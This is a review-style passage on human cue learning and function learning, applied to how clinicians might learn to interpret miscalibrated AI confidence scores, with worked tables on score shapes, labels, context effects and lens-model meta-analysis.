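In Castellan's experiment with shapes and arrows, giving students the cue validities made them perform worse, even though such information usually helps in numerical tasks. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation. In three experiments with categorical cues, feedback was effective when it helped people infer which outcome each value of a cue favoured. Castellan's weights had no sign, so a student given a weight of .6 for shape would learn that shape mattered, but not whether a square meant left or right.

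People in the 2009 experiments seem to have used each cue's direction to add up the evidence for each outcome, although the true relation was nonlinear. Adding up evidence this way is a reasonable approximation when every cue has a stable direction. It would fail for an AI score that is a good sign up to 90% and a bad sign above that.

### Later evidence of a bias toward rising lines

Later researchers mostly studied *function learning*, in which people learn how one continuous quantity depends on another, often without noise. Busemeyer and colleagues reviewed this work and ranked relations from easiest to hardest to learn: rising lines, rising curves, falling relations, relations that change direction, and relations that rise and fall repeatedly.

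Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *A rational model of function learning*, compiled the average errors from several of these experiments. In one, the average error was .15 for a straight line, .23 for a power curve that gradually flattened and .39 for an S-shaped curve. In another, it was .18 for a line, .28 for a curve with one change of direction and .68 for a cyclic curve. Although the S-shaped curve always rose, it was harder than the curve that changed direction, relative to the line in the same experiment. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to treat the ranking as exact.

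The most striking evidence of the bias comes from chains of learners. Lucas and colleagues describe experiments by Kalish and colleagues (2007) in which each person learned a relation from a set of examples, and that person's answers became the examples for the next person. Whether a chain began with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points, the answers tended to converge on a rising line through zero with a slope of one. For an AI score, that line is perfect calibration. Falling lines often persisted for part of the chain, so people seem to find them plausible too.

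Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues, in *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes*, expressed such expectations as probabilities. Their model starts with a probability of .50 for a rising line, .40 for a falling line, .09 for a quadratic curve and .01 for any other curve. A quadratic curve therefore becomes more probable than a rising line only if the data are more than 5.6 times as likely under the quadratic. For any other curve, the data must be more than 50 times as likely. Models of this type reproduced the order of difficulty better than earlier ones. But Griffiths and colleagues chose these probabilities themselves, and .40 for a falling line seems high given how badly Schmitt and Dudycha's students did.

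Koh (1993) found an exception to the rule that straight-line relations are easier to learn. People learned a power function quickly and accurately, but at first made systematic errors on a straight line that starts above zero. The errors shrank with practice. Koh concluded that people had started by assuming a power function, which passes through zero. People may therefore expect zero to go with zero. A confidence score that is always ten points too high violates this expectation, even though its relation to accuracy is a straight line.

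### Five shapes of AI score

The table applies these findings to five miscalibrated scores, ordered from the shape that should be easiest to learn to the one that should be hardest. The middle columns give the percentage of answers that are right at each displayed score. The last two columns assume that all six displayed scores are equally common. One gives the correlation between being right and a straight-line reading in which higher scores are always better, and the other gives the correlation for a user who has learned the true shape.

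| Shape | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% | Rising-line reading | True shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 88 | .30 | .30 |
| Compressed | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 84 | .16 | .16 |
| Flat above 90% | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | .28 | .29 |
| Reversed | 98 | 88 | 78 | 68 | 64 | 60 | −.32 | .32 |
| Dips at the top | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 70 | .14 | .22 |

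The shifted score should be easy to learn because it has the direction and form that people expect. The user only has to learn to subtract ten points, and every case provides evidence about the size of the shift. After about 75 cases, the ten-point gap would be about two standard errors for an ideal observer. Koh's results suggest that people would misread the score at first and then gradually correct themselves.

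Accuracy also rises in a straight line with the compressed score, but only half as fast. Users will probably learn quickly that higher scores mean higher accuracy, and then overestimate the difference, as people tend to do with weak cues. In another 1976 experiment, Brehmer found this error with a cue of validity .56, and the compressed score predicts whether a single answer is right much less well (.16). Users may therefore keep trusting the highest scores too much.

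Someone who treats the flat score as a rising line loses almost nothing in correlation, so they have little reason to notice the mistake. The mistake could still matter a great deal in some decisions. A doctor who skips the second scan whenever the score is 98% would expect 2% of those answers to be wrong, when 10% are.

The reversed score is as informative as the shifted one, but reading it in the usual way is worse than ignoring it. Users have to give up the first rule on Brehmer's list, which many of Li and Steyvers's participants struggled to do. This may be even harder for a doctor who thinks about the chance of a fracture instead of the chance that the AI is right. If the AI is equally accurate for both answers, the chance of a fracture is 40% after "no fracture, 98%", 2% after "no fracture, 60%", 98% after "fracture, 60%" and 60% after "fracture, 98%". As the AI's stated chance of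 a fracture rises, the actual chance falls, jumps and falls again, so the doctor can't correct the stated chance by simply reversing it.

The score that dips at the top should be the hardest to learn, because the rising line works well up to 90% and fails only after that. Even an ideal observer would need about 30 cases at each score to separate accuracy at 90% from accuracy at 98% by two standard errors. With six equally common scores, that means 180 cases, or more than a year at three known outcomes a week. If scores of 98% are rare, learning would take longer, and users would probably guess what a 98% means by extending the line from lower scores. *The conceptual basis of function learning and extrapolation* favours a model in which people learn associations for the values they have seen and use a rule to go beyond them.

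The difficulty is in learning these relations from outcomes, so a hospital could instead tell its doctors that answers marked 98% are right only 70% of the time. It could also let them practise on old cases sorted from the lowest score to the highest. Busemeyer and colleagues report that an orderly sequence helped people learn relations that change direction, though it made no difference for increasing linear relations.

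## Experiments on cue names and prior beliefs

Someone who sees "90% confident" beside an AI's answer has an idea of what it means before seeing any outcomes. Participants in most cue-learning experiments have much less to go on, because researchers choose cues such as bars, shapes and unnamed numbers to keep prior knowledge out. Bröder, Undorf and Gututui (2025) explain in *A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes* that a researcher can give an abstract cue any relation to the outcome, and participants can't guess that relation from what they already know. They also note that participants bring unknown amounts of knowledge to real objects and may use features that the researcher never recorded.

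Even plain shapes can carry some meaning, as when a circle reminded students of the letter O. An AI score carries far more, so experiments with abstract cues may be a poor guide to how people treat a score at first. Researchers have studied the difference between abstract and meaningful cues by giving cues names. A name is *congruent* if it leads people to expect the true relation, and *incongruent* if it leads them to expect a false one.

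### Names that fit the task

In two experiments that Holzworth summarizes, Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) had 160 undergraduates predict one number from two others. Some students were told they were predicting a loan applicant's credit score from average monthly debt and average number of creditors. Others saw only the labels "criterion", "Cue 1" and "Cue 2". Students with named cues had higher achievement and matching, whether predictability (Re) was .52 or .92. They were also more consistent in the less predictable task.

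The names removed the usual disadvantage of negative relations. Students with abstract cues did better when the cues were positive, but students with named cues did about equally well with either kind. People expect heavy debt to go with a low credit score, so the names presumably led students to expect a negative relation. Still, the names did not make negative relations easier than positive ones. In Muchinsky's 1973 dissertation, students did better with positive cues even when the names suggested a negative relation, so a name may only partly offset people's preference for positive relations.

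Informative cue names can replace some training. Adelman (1981) compared ordinary outcome feedback with *cognitive feedback*, which is statistical information about the task and the person's own judgments. In the main experiment, with 60 undergraduates, cognitive feedback led to higher achievement when the task's content gave no hint about how the cues related to the outcome, even if the task was perfectly predictable. When the content suggested the right relations, outcome feedback worked just as well. Hendrix and Dudycha (1981) tested 150 people and found that those given named cues could perform very well without seeing outcomes or a description of the cues' validities.

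Cue names seem to help less when the relations between cues and outcome are nonlinear. In an experiment by Koele (1980) with 60 students, the names made predictions more consistent but did not bring the students' rules any closer to the true ones. Students with named cues did describe the relations better afterwards, so they may have known more about them than they could apply when making predictions.

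### Names that contradict the task

Miller (1971), also in Holzworth's bibliography, asked 444 people to predict the examination results of 90 students from three cues: a mid-term result, an essay mark and a score on a test of coolness in examinations. Forty-nine participants were clinicians, 49 were statisticians and the rest were first-year university students. Miller told everyone how strongly each cue correlated with the examination result, but only one of the nine conditions used the cues' real names. The other eight used false names or none.

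Everyone except the statisticians did worse when the names conflicted with the correlations, so a misleading name can worsen predictions even when people know the true figures. Hendrix and Dudycha's results suggest one possible reason. People without statistical training could not use such figures to improve their predictions, so the name may have been the only information that meant anything to them.

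Sniezek (1986) found that incongruent names could also be useful. In one experiment, 60 undergraduates predicted an outcome from two cues whose names implied that one was more valid than the other. In another, 89 undergraduates had a single cue whose name implied a positive or negative relation. Students knew both tasks better with congruent names than with incongruent or abstract ones. But students with incongruent names were more consistent than those with abstract names in the two-cue task, and knew more about the relation in the one-cue task. Warg and Brehmer (1982) also reported that both congruent and incongruent content helped people learn.

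Sniezek suggested that names help people retrieve a rule from memory and reduce the number of rules they consider, and that people can reinterpret a name to fit what they see. A student who starts with a definite wrong guess can also see outcomes contradict it, while a student looking at "Cue 1" has no such guess to check. Miller's participants had to trust a stated correlation over a familiar name, while Sniezek's could test the name against outcomes. This may be why contradictory names were clearly harmful only in Miller's experiment.

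Names can also lead people to find relations that aren't there. In a 1981 experiment by Camerer, the outcomes depended on people's own judgments, not on the cues. People still used many cues and combinations of cues, which they inferred from the names and from chance patterns, and became overconfident. A similar problem could arise if a hospital gave the most careful treatment to patients whose AI answers had high scores. Those patients might do well because of the treatment, but the doctors would credit the score.

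### Misleading faces and inconspicuous shoes

Two recent lines of research used pictures instead of names, and congruence meant something different in each. In *The True Nature of the Congruence-Incongruence Effect and Varying Learning Trajectories*, Scholten describes the face experiments behind the diffusion-model analysis. In these experiments, a cue was congruent when its appearance matched its meaning, so trustworthy-looking faces went with "truth" rather than "lie". Across the two experiments (258 people in total), the incongruent group was less accurate, more uncertain and slower to settle on a good strategy.

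Scholten added the gambling task in the second experiment to test whether people had difficulty only when judging honesty or whenever a pleasant-looking cue predicted an unpleasant outcome. Participants who saw misleading faces eventually caught up in this task, which suggests that expectations may be harder to unlearn when they concern the thing being judged, as "confidence" does when a user judges whether an answer is right.

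In the cartoon experiment by Bröder and colleagues, congruence meant that the most conspicuous features were also the most important, and it had nothing to do with beliefs. First, 51 people rated how similar pairs of characters looked. The kind of animal affected these ratings most, and the shoes least. Another 99 people then estimated each character's "social status" in an imaginary country, with feedback for 120 trials and without it for 30.

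| Effect on the correct answer | Congruent condition | Incongruent condition |
|---|---|---|
| 46 points | Animal | Shoes |
| 31 points | Clothing | Hat |
| 15 points | Hat | Equipment |
| 8 points | Equipment | Clothing |
| None | Shoes | Animal |

In the trials without feedback, the root mean square error averaged 26.2 in the congruent condition and 35.1 in the incongruent one. Someone who answered 50 every time would have had an error of about 40, so the incongruent group had learned little. In the last 30 trials with feedback, 28 of the 54 people in the incongruent group made judgments that correlated less than .20 with the right answers, compared with 7 of 45 in the congruent group.

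The instructions told these participants the direction of every feature in advance, such as which hats tended to go with higher status. They still had to learn how much each feature mattered, and most of the difference between the groups came from finding the most important one. Doctors may therefore underuse an AI score shown in small grey type beside a large image, even if the hospital has explained what a high score means.

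### Protecting a belief or combining it with evidence

People who keep a wrong belief after seeing contrary cases may be protecting it, or they may not have seen enough evidence. Bayes' theorem shows how many cases should change someone's mind. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that answers marked "90%" are right 90% of the time, and thinks the only other possibility is 70%. The odds in favour of the 90% figure start at 19 to 1. A wrong answer is three times as likely if the true accuracy is 70% (.30 against .10), so each error divides the odds by 3. Each right answer multiplies them by .90/.70, or about 1.29.

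Three errors in a row would overturn the belief, because dividing 19 by 27 leaves odds below even. But an AI that is right 70% of the time will rarely make three errors in a row at the start. A more typical run is 20 cases with 6 errors, which brings the odds to just below even. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed on average. In each row, the doctor compares the stated 90% with the AI's true accuracy.

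| True accuracy of answers marked "90%" | Cases needed if the doctor starts 95% sure | Cases needed if the doctor starts 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 70% | 19 | 30 |
| 85% | 241 | 376 |

A doctor who still believes the AI's confidence score after a dozen cases may therefore be rational. If the AI's true accuracy is 85%, a doctor who learns three outcomes a week could reasonably keep believing the score for more than a year and a half, even if the AI marked every answer "90%".

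A doctor can also protect the belief by explaining errors away. Suppose the doctor sees 100 cases with 30 errors, but dismisses half the errors as odd wrists or poor images and forgets about them. Counting all 30 errors would leave the doctor practically certain that the stated figure was wrong. Counting only 15 raises the odds in its favour from 19 to 1 to about 58 to 1, so the doctor becomes *more* confident in an inaccurate score. Some excuses will be sound, since a second scan can also miss a fracture. The mistake is to look for excuses only when the AI is wrong. A doctor who discarded right and wrong answers equally often would learn more slowly but reach the correct conclusion.

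The experiments show signs of both processes. In a review that Holzworth lists, Alloy and Tabachnik (1984) argued that expectations and current evidence jointly determine how strongly people and animals think two events are related. This is what combining the two would produce, but it doesn't show that people weight them correctly. Miller's results are harder to defend as rational because the stated correlations were not weak evidence, though participants may not have understood or believed them. In Adelman's 1977 dissertation, when the task's content was misleading, cognitive feedback did no better than outcome feedback until Adelman took steps to keep people motivated. The 1981 work found that the feedback's credibility also mattered. Some apparent stubbornness may therefore be lack of effort or doubt about the source.

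The belief that a cue is useful at all seems especially hard to change. Alm and Brehmer (1980) gave students tasks with a random cue, and many never learned that it was random. In a 1982 experiment with 48 undergraduates, the two researchers found that people behaved in much the same way whether the cue was random or had a validity of .40. Björkman and Nilsson (1982) told 48 people, in effect, that a cue was informative, but made the outcome depend on their own judgments. People reduced their errors only when doing so preserved a regular relation between the cue and the outcome. So people can slowly revise their beliefs about a cue's direction and strength, but they may keep using a worthless AI score indefinitely.

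In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, Byun found that people who had learned a relation still tended to fall back on prior knowledge when predicting outside the range they had trained on. Similarly, a doctor who has learned from experience that answers marked "80%" are right only 65% of the time may still take the first "99%" at face value.

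### What the words on the screen imply

"90% confident" implies that higher scores are safer, that the score is a percentage, and that nine in ten such answers are right. Most users will probably accept all three on the first trial and assume that the figure means the same for every kind of case. Users should learn from outcomes to adjust the percentage if it is far off at scores they see often. They are unlikely to learn to correct a five-point error, or a larger one at a score they seldom see. If higher scores go with less accurate answers, users should find this harder to learn than with an unnamed number, although Sniezek's results leave open the possibility that a clear expectation makes the contradiction easier to notice.

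Other displays imply less. The labelling experiments did not compare different wordings of one score, so the entries below are predictions.

| Display | Likely assumption on the first trial | What outcomes are likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| "90% confident" | Nine in ten such answers are right | A large error in the percentage |
| "90" | Higher is better, but the scale is unclear | The scale, slowly, as with an abstract cue |
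| Green, amber or red | Green answers are safe to accept | Trust in green, if green answers are often wrong |
| "High confidence" | The answer is very probably right | Only a gross mismatch, because the phrase gives no rate to check |

Replacing numbers with a few categories can lose little information. Suppose a calibrated score takes the values 60, 70, 80, 90, 94 and 98% equally often. Its correlation with being right is .35. Grouping the values in pairs under three colours reduces this to .33, and splitting them into "low confidence" and "high confidence" reduces it to .31. Users would also learn faster how often the AI is right in each category. If they found out three outcomes a week, they would need 40 weeks to see 20 cases at each of the six scores, but only about 13 to see 20 in each of two categories. The disadvantage is that a doctor who skips the second scan only when the risk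 of error is 2% can't use "high confidence", which here covers risks from 2% to 10%.

Colour may also change how strongly people react. Ganzach (1993), whose work Holzworth summarizes, found in an experiment with 290 undergraduates that people made more extreme predictions when they saw a cue visually than when they saw it as a number. The effect depended on how much feedback they had received, and it disappeared when the cue was highly valid. Kerkar (1984) found in a set of experiments that people weighted cues differently with numerical and graphical displays but were equally accurate with both. A coloured bar could therefore make a mediocre score seem more decisive without helping people use it better.

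The word "confident" implies that the AI may be wrong, but this hint may not change how users learn. In Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1980), students approached tasks whose content suggested uncertain relations in the same way as other tasks.

Changing a score's misleading name may work better than waiting for people to learn from outcomes. A score that rises as answers become less reliable could be called "risk of error", so that its name matches its direction, though Muchinsky's dissertation suggests that people might still find it harder to use than a score that rises with reliability. A miscalibrated "90% confident" could become "70% of answers with this score were right". An experiment by Summers, Taliaferro and Fletcher (1970) gives some reason to prefer a measured record to a system's own estimate. They had 96 undergraduates predict another person's judgments about developing countries.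 Students who received a statistical analysis of that person's past judgments did better than those who received the person's own description, whether in words or numbers.

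## Experiments on cues whose meaning depends on context

The same confidence score can mean different things for different kinds of patients. Suppose a hospital has two equally common types of patient, A and B, and the AI gives half of each type a high score and half a low one. On type A, the AI is right 90% of the time when its score is high and 50% of the time when it is low. On type B, it is right 50% of the time when its score is high and 90% of the time when it is low. This is a *configural relation*, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the value of another.

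The table shows how often the AI is right in this example and in a milder, more realistic one. In the milder example, half the patients are children, the high score is "90%" and the low score is "70%". The score is well calibrated for adults but overconfident for children.

| | Type A | Type B | Both types | Adults | Children | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 90% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
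| Low score | 50% | 90% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| All scores | 70% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |

A doctor who ignores type in the first example could reasonably conclude that the score is worthless, because the AI is right 70% of the time at both scores. Type looks worthless too, because the AI is right on 70% of patients of each type. Suppose the doctor, working alone, is right on 75% of every kind of patient. If the doctor doesn't know how type and score combine, the best choice is to ignore the AI, which gets 150 of 200 patients right. A doctor who does know can follow the AI on the 100 patients where it is right 90% of the time, judge the rest alone, and get 165 right.

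A doctor has much less to learn in the milder example. Starting from 72.5%, the doctor could add or subtract 7.5 points for the score and another 7.5 for age, and be within 2.5 points of the truth for all four kinds of case. So the doctor only has to learn that the AI is less reliable with children, and can treat age as an ordinary additive cue. A doctor who ignores age will learn that "90%" means 80%, which is ten points too low for adults and ten too high for children.

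### Whether people learn from combinations

People sometimes divide a task by context even when they don't need to. In a 1966 experiment by Azuma and Cronbach, which Holzworth summarizes, people estimated a number from several features and then saw the right answer. A single weighted sum would have worked for every case, but people separated the cases into regions and found a rule for each. Azuma and Cronbach thought people might later merge these rules into one. A doctor might likewise learn what an AI confidence score means for wrists and for shoulders separately, without anyone suggesting it. If the score means the same for both, separating them slows learning, because each rule draws on only some of the cases.

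Brehmer (1969) found that 40 undergraduates could learn configural relations when the task contained them, and argued that people had seemed to use cues only additively because researchers had given them only additive tasks. Edgell and Castellan (1973) confirmed this in three experiments with 198 undergraduates. The students learned to use a combination of two cues both when only the combination was informative and when one or both cues were also informative on their own.

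In Thorngate's 1973 dissertation, people predicted how married and single men and women would answer a yes-or-no question. When only the combination of sex and marital status mattered, people learned it almost as fast as others learned a single characteristic. When a single characteristic mattered as well, they learned the combination more slowly. Norman (1974) found that a rule depending on which of two movements was longer was slightly easier to learn than one depending on which came first, although only the first rule was configural, meaning that the effect of one cue depended on another. People can therefore find a relation natural even when it is complicated to express in a regression model.

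Students in one experiment mostly learned how useful a feature was on average, even though its usefulness depended on context. In *The Utilization of Configural Indicators in Decision Making*, Edgell, Harbison and colleagues gave 181 students 400 trials of diagnosing two strains of flu from coloured figures. For some students, colour was right 90% of the time when the figure was one size and 50% of the time when it was the other, and shape never mattered. Over the last 80 trials, their average utilizations imply that they followed colour on about 75% of trials when it was informative and 67% when it was not. For other students, shape took the place of colour, and they followed it on about 68% of trials when it was informative and 54% when it was not. A perfect student would have followed the feature every time when it was informative and guessed otherwise, which would mean following it on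 about 50% of the uninformative trials.

Students did better when size determined *which* of the other two features mattered. They followed the informative feature on about 77% of trials and the uninformative one on about 55%. Edgell and colleagues argue that this arrangement is more familiar, since one symptom often leads a physician to ask about a second symptom and not a third. They found the same advantage in their next experiment, with 407 students, whichever feature determined which of the other two mattered, although one of the six comparisons was not statistically significant. A doctor may therefore find it easier to learn to trust the score for adults and their own judgment for children than to learn that the score is less informative for children.

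The advantage disappeared when Edgell and colleagues replaced the figures with three separate symptoms, such as a stuffy or runny nose. The 96 students made little or no use of the combinations, with utilizations between .00 and .03 where the validity was .20. In an earlier paper, *Separable and unitary stimuli in nonmetric multiple-cue probability learning*, Edgell and Morrissey found that presenting cues as parts of one figure helped people use combinations in a difficult task but made no difference in an easier one. An AI score and the patient's age usually appear in different places, so displaying them together might help, though none of these experiments tested such a display.

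What people learn in one context can also affect how they respond in another. In a 1973 experiment, Brehmer had 96 high school students learn pairs of single-cue tasks at the same time. They learned to respond differently to the two tasks, but less so than when they learned the same tasks one at a time. Weak cues also interfered with learning strong ones more than strong cues interfered with learning weak ones. If this applies to AI scores, a doctor who sees adults and children in the same clinic will treat their scores too similarly, and may mainly underuse the more reliable scores for adults.

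### Strategies in the weather prediction task

To discover that one cue changes the meaning of another, people have to consider both at once. Many participants in the weather prediction task apparently don't do this at first. Gluck, Shohamy and Myers compared each person's choices with several strategies. According to *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*, about 80–90% of people began with the *singleton* strategy, learning what each card means when it appears alone and guessing when there are several. Some later switched to combining cards. *Strategy Development and Feedback Processing During Complex Category Learning* notes that people who combined cards late in training chose better than those who used the singleton strategy.

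The pattern frequencies in the sea-animal version by Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues show how well each strategy could do. The percentages below are for someone who applies the strategy perfectly on the 93 trials that had a better choice.

| Strategy | Better choices |
|---|---|
| Learn each cue alone and guess when there are several | 65% |
| Watch for one weak cue and ignore the rest | 66–67% |
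| Watch for one strong cue and ignore the rest | 89–92% |
| Give all four cues equal weight and guess when they tie | 93% |
| Learn every pattern except those containing both strong cues | 96% |
| Combine all the cues with the right weights | 100% |

The twenty successful adults in that experiment averaged 76%, so they would have done better by relying on one strong cue from the start. A doctor could likewise do quite well by looking only at the AI score, and would then have little reason to find out whether its meaning varies between patients.

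The figure of 80–90% may be too high. Later researchers argued that the matching procedure had counted people with no strategy as singleton users. The two are easy to confuse because a singleton user guesses on most trials. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues add that choosing the closest strategy for each person doesn't rule out others that fit nearly as well. People's own accounts don't resolve this either, because they did not always agree with the strategy that best fitted their choices.

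### Training on one cue at a time

If people learn single cues more easily than combinations, it may help to start with single cues. Mi and Summerfield tested this in *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*. Six shapes each gave some evidence for sun or rain. In the first experiment, 50 people trained mainly on one shape at a time and 59 trained on three at once. Both groups then practised with three shapes and took a test with three shapes and no feedback. The group trained mainly on single shapes did better, even though its training was less like the test. Its odds of making the better choice were about 57% higher, equivalent to going from 70% to 79% correct. Two further experiments, with 83 and 52 people, found the same advantage.

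Mi and Summerfield explain this by how people assign credit. When several cues appear together, a person can adjust them all by the error in their combined prediction, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, or adjust each as if it alone had predicted the outcome. The second method takes less effort but gives weak cues too much weight and strong cues too little, so it may also contribute to flattened weights. With only one cue, the two methods are identical. A model that switched between the methods fitted people's choices better than models that used only one.

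The explanation also correctly predicted the results of other training schedules. People who trained on three shapes at once did as well as the single-shape group if most combinations strongly favoured one outcome, and worse than everyone else if most were nearly balanced. People who moved from one shape to three, or from three to one, also did as well as the single-shape group. A hospital could therefore place practice cases that show only the AI score at any point in training, and choose mostly clear cases for the rest.

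This advice depends on the cues being additive, as Mi and Summerfield acknowledge. With patient types A and B, the doctor would learn nothing from practicing on one cue at a time, because when each cue is considered alone, the AI is right 70% of the time at either score and on either type. The same practice would teach the doctor most of what they need to know when the patients are adults and children.

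### Rules and remembered cases

A doctor who has learned about types A and B could have done it in two ways. One is to form a rule, such as "high scores are good for adults and bad for children". The other is to judge each new patient by the most similar remembered cases, as the RASHNL model does. In the simplest of these *exemplar models*, the prediction is an average of past outcomes weighted by similarity:

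predicted accuracy = sum of (similarity × outcome) / sum of similarities

The two methods can give opposite answers for a new kind of patient. Suppose every type A patient so far was an adult without a plaster cast, scanned on the main machine, and every type B patient was a child in a cast, scanned on a portable machine. The next patient is an adult in a cast, scanned on the portable machine. In the table, each difference between two cases, including a difference in score, multiplies their similarity by one fifth.

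| How the doctor learned | Expected accuracy, high score | Expected accuracy, low score |
|---|---|---|
| Added up the cues separately | 70% | 70% |
| Rule based on age | 90% | 50% |
| Rule based on the machine | 50% | 90% |
| Remembered cases | 61% | 79% |

The remembered cases favour the type B pattern because this patient shares two features with type B and only one with type A. The doctor who uses a rule will be either exactly right or badly wrong, depending on whether age or the machine caused the AI's failures. The earlier cases could not show which was the cause, because the features always occurred together.

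There is evidence for both kinds of learning. Thorngate's participants estimated the answers of a specific type of person, such as married women, faster than those of everyone with one characteristic, such as all women. For types they had not yet learned, they seemed to extrapolate from similar types. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley also found advantages for exemplar models in tasks where people learned to classify cases from uncertain feedback.

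Mi and Summerfield's results suggest that people learn general weights rather than memorize combinations, at least when feedback is noisy. In their second experiment, people trained on only half of the possible sets of three shapes and did about as well on the other half. They did better on the sets they had seen only when the feedback always favoured the better choice, perhaps because they had memorized those sets. AI systems make errors irregularly, so doctors probably can't rely much on memory for particular combinations.

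Studies of noise-free categories suggest how hard a pattern like the one for types A and B should be to learn. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) compared six kinds of category. As Wills et al. (2020) recount, a category defined by one feature and an "exclusive-or" category, such as "white squares or black triangles", were both easier than one that combined three features so that no single feature was decisive. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) found the same order of difficulty. The cases in which the AI is right 90% of the time have the exclusive-or form, since they are high scores on type A or low scores on type B. People can learn such a pattern when it is exact, but a third relevant feature may make it much harder.

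### Learning where an AI system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied this question to AI in *Beyond Accuracy*. They hired online workers to check objects on a simulated assembly line with the help of an invented AI system called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned four cents if it was right and lost sixteen if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

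Workers improved with practice. They earned more when a single combination of two features, such as "red and square", covered Marvin's errors than when two such combinations did. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, and they learned better when Marvin's errors followed the pattern without exceptions.

Marvin always failed on small circles, but one worker learned this in stages, even though there were only three features to consider and the pattern had no exceptions. The worker first learned to override Marvin only on small red circles, and kept losing money on small blue ones. After learning about the blue ones, the worker made another mistake on a red one, and only then treated all small circles alike. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45.

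These results probably overstate what people can learn. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, and Marvin displayed no confidence score, so workers had one fewer variable to combine. The errors of more recent AI systems rarely follow such simple patterns. Few researchers have followed up on the comparison, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still described prior research on different patterns of AI error as scarce.

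Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged whether videos showed stalled or flowing blood vessels, with help from an AI. For some users the AI made more errors on one kind of video, and for others its errors were balanced. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know or were unsure what types of errors it made. Only 9 of the 33 users whose AI was worse on one kind identified which, even though the context was a single variable with two values and the AI's answer showed how it had classified the video.

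Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested whether an AI's failures on one kind of question affect people's trust in it on another. Participants saw an AI's answers to invented trivia and maths questions, along with its confidence, and bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right. For part of the session, the AI gave confident wrong answers to one kind of question only. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, so trust fell more than half as much on questions where the AI had not failed.

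Some spread to other kinds of questions is sensible, because a few errors are weak evidence that only one kind is affected. The failures were also temporary, so the experiment tested how people reacted to a lapse rather than whether they could learn a lasting difference. Still, the result agrees with Brehmer's 1973 finding that people respond to two contexts too similarly.

### How many context variables people can learn

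Every yes-or-no context variable doubles the number of combinations a doctor must learn. An ideal observer needs about 9 cases of each combination to distinguish 90% accuracy from 50% by two standard errors, and about 30 to distinguish 90% from 70%. The table assumes that the score has two levels, that all combinations are equally common, and that the doctor learns the outcomes of three cases a week.

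| Context variables | Combinations with the score | Weeks to tell 90% from 50% | Weeks to tell 90% from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 80 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 160 |

People will usually need longer. Edgell's students had one context variable and 400 trials with immediate feedback, and still used much less of the configural information than was available. Edgell and colleagues report that people use even less of it as tasks become more complex. People who learn from outcomes alone will therefore probably learn to use only one context variable, and adjust for it only partly. That variable will probably be conspicuous, have two values, and make a large difference to what the score means. They might learn a second if the AI fails almost every time in one simple combination, as Marvin did, but these experiments give no good reason to expect them to learn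 a third.

Designers can help users account for context. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular subgroups. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reduced the context to one number. Its 272 participants predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's confidence, and others saw its accuracy on similar individuals, as calculated by a second model. Both displays helped participants decide when to follow the AI, and the accuracy figure seemed slightly better.

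The small difference is hard to interpret. Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the two numbers were both above 80% or both below it, so the advice was mostly the same across displays. The second model was also only 66% accurate at identifying the AI's errors, compared with 50% for guessing. A hospital that knows its score is overconfident for children can more simply recalibrate the score for them, so that doctors see 70% instead of 90% and have no exception to learn.

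## Pooled results from five decades of lens-model studies

Most of the experiments described so far tested a few dozen to a few hundred people on one or two tasks, and some of their results conflict. Karelaia and Hogarth pooled many such studies using the lens model equation, whose terms have the same meaning in tasks as different as forecasting weather and judging coloured shapes. The version published in 2008 covers 249 task environments from 86 papers, where an environment is one judgment task under one set of conditions. Their open working paper from 2007 covers 259 environments from 78 papers, and all the detailed figures below come from it. On average, each environment had 19 participants, who made 88 judgments each.

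### Average achievement and its components

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (ra) | .55 | .57 |
| Matching (G) | .81 | .91 |
| Consistency (Rs) | .80 | .83 |
| Predictability (Re) | .79 | .81 |

If judgments and outcomes were both yes-or-no and evenly split, an achievement of .55 would mean being right about 78% of the time. The means of the other three measures suggest that imperfect weights, inconsistency and unpredictable outcomes each reduced people's possible achievement by about a fifth. But the medians suggest that in a typical environment inconsistency reduced it by 17% and imperfect weights by only 9%. Mean matching is lower than the median because people matched very badly in a minority of environments. So people usually know roughly how to weight the cues but apply this knowledge inconsistently, and in some tasks they get the weights badly wrong.

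Predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−.01) or consistency (.08), so people used the available information about as well in noisy tasks as in predictable ones. This seems to conflict with Uhl's 1966 experiment, in which people relied less on the cues as noise increased. But the pooled studies differed in many other ways, which could hide an effect that appears when an experiment varies only the noise.

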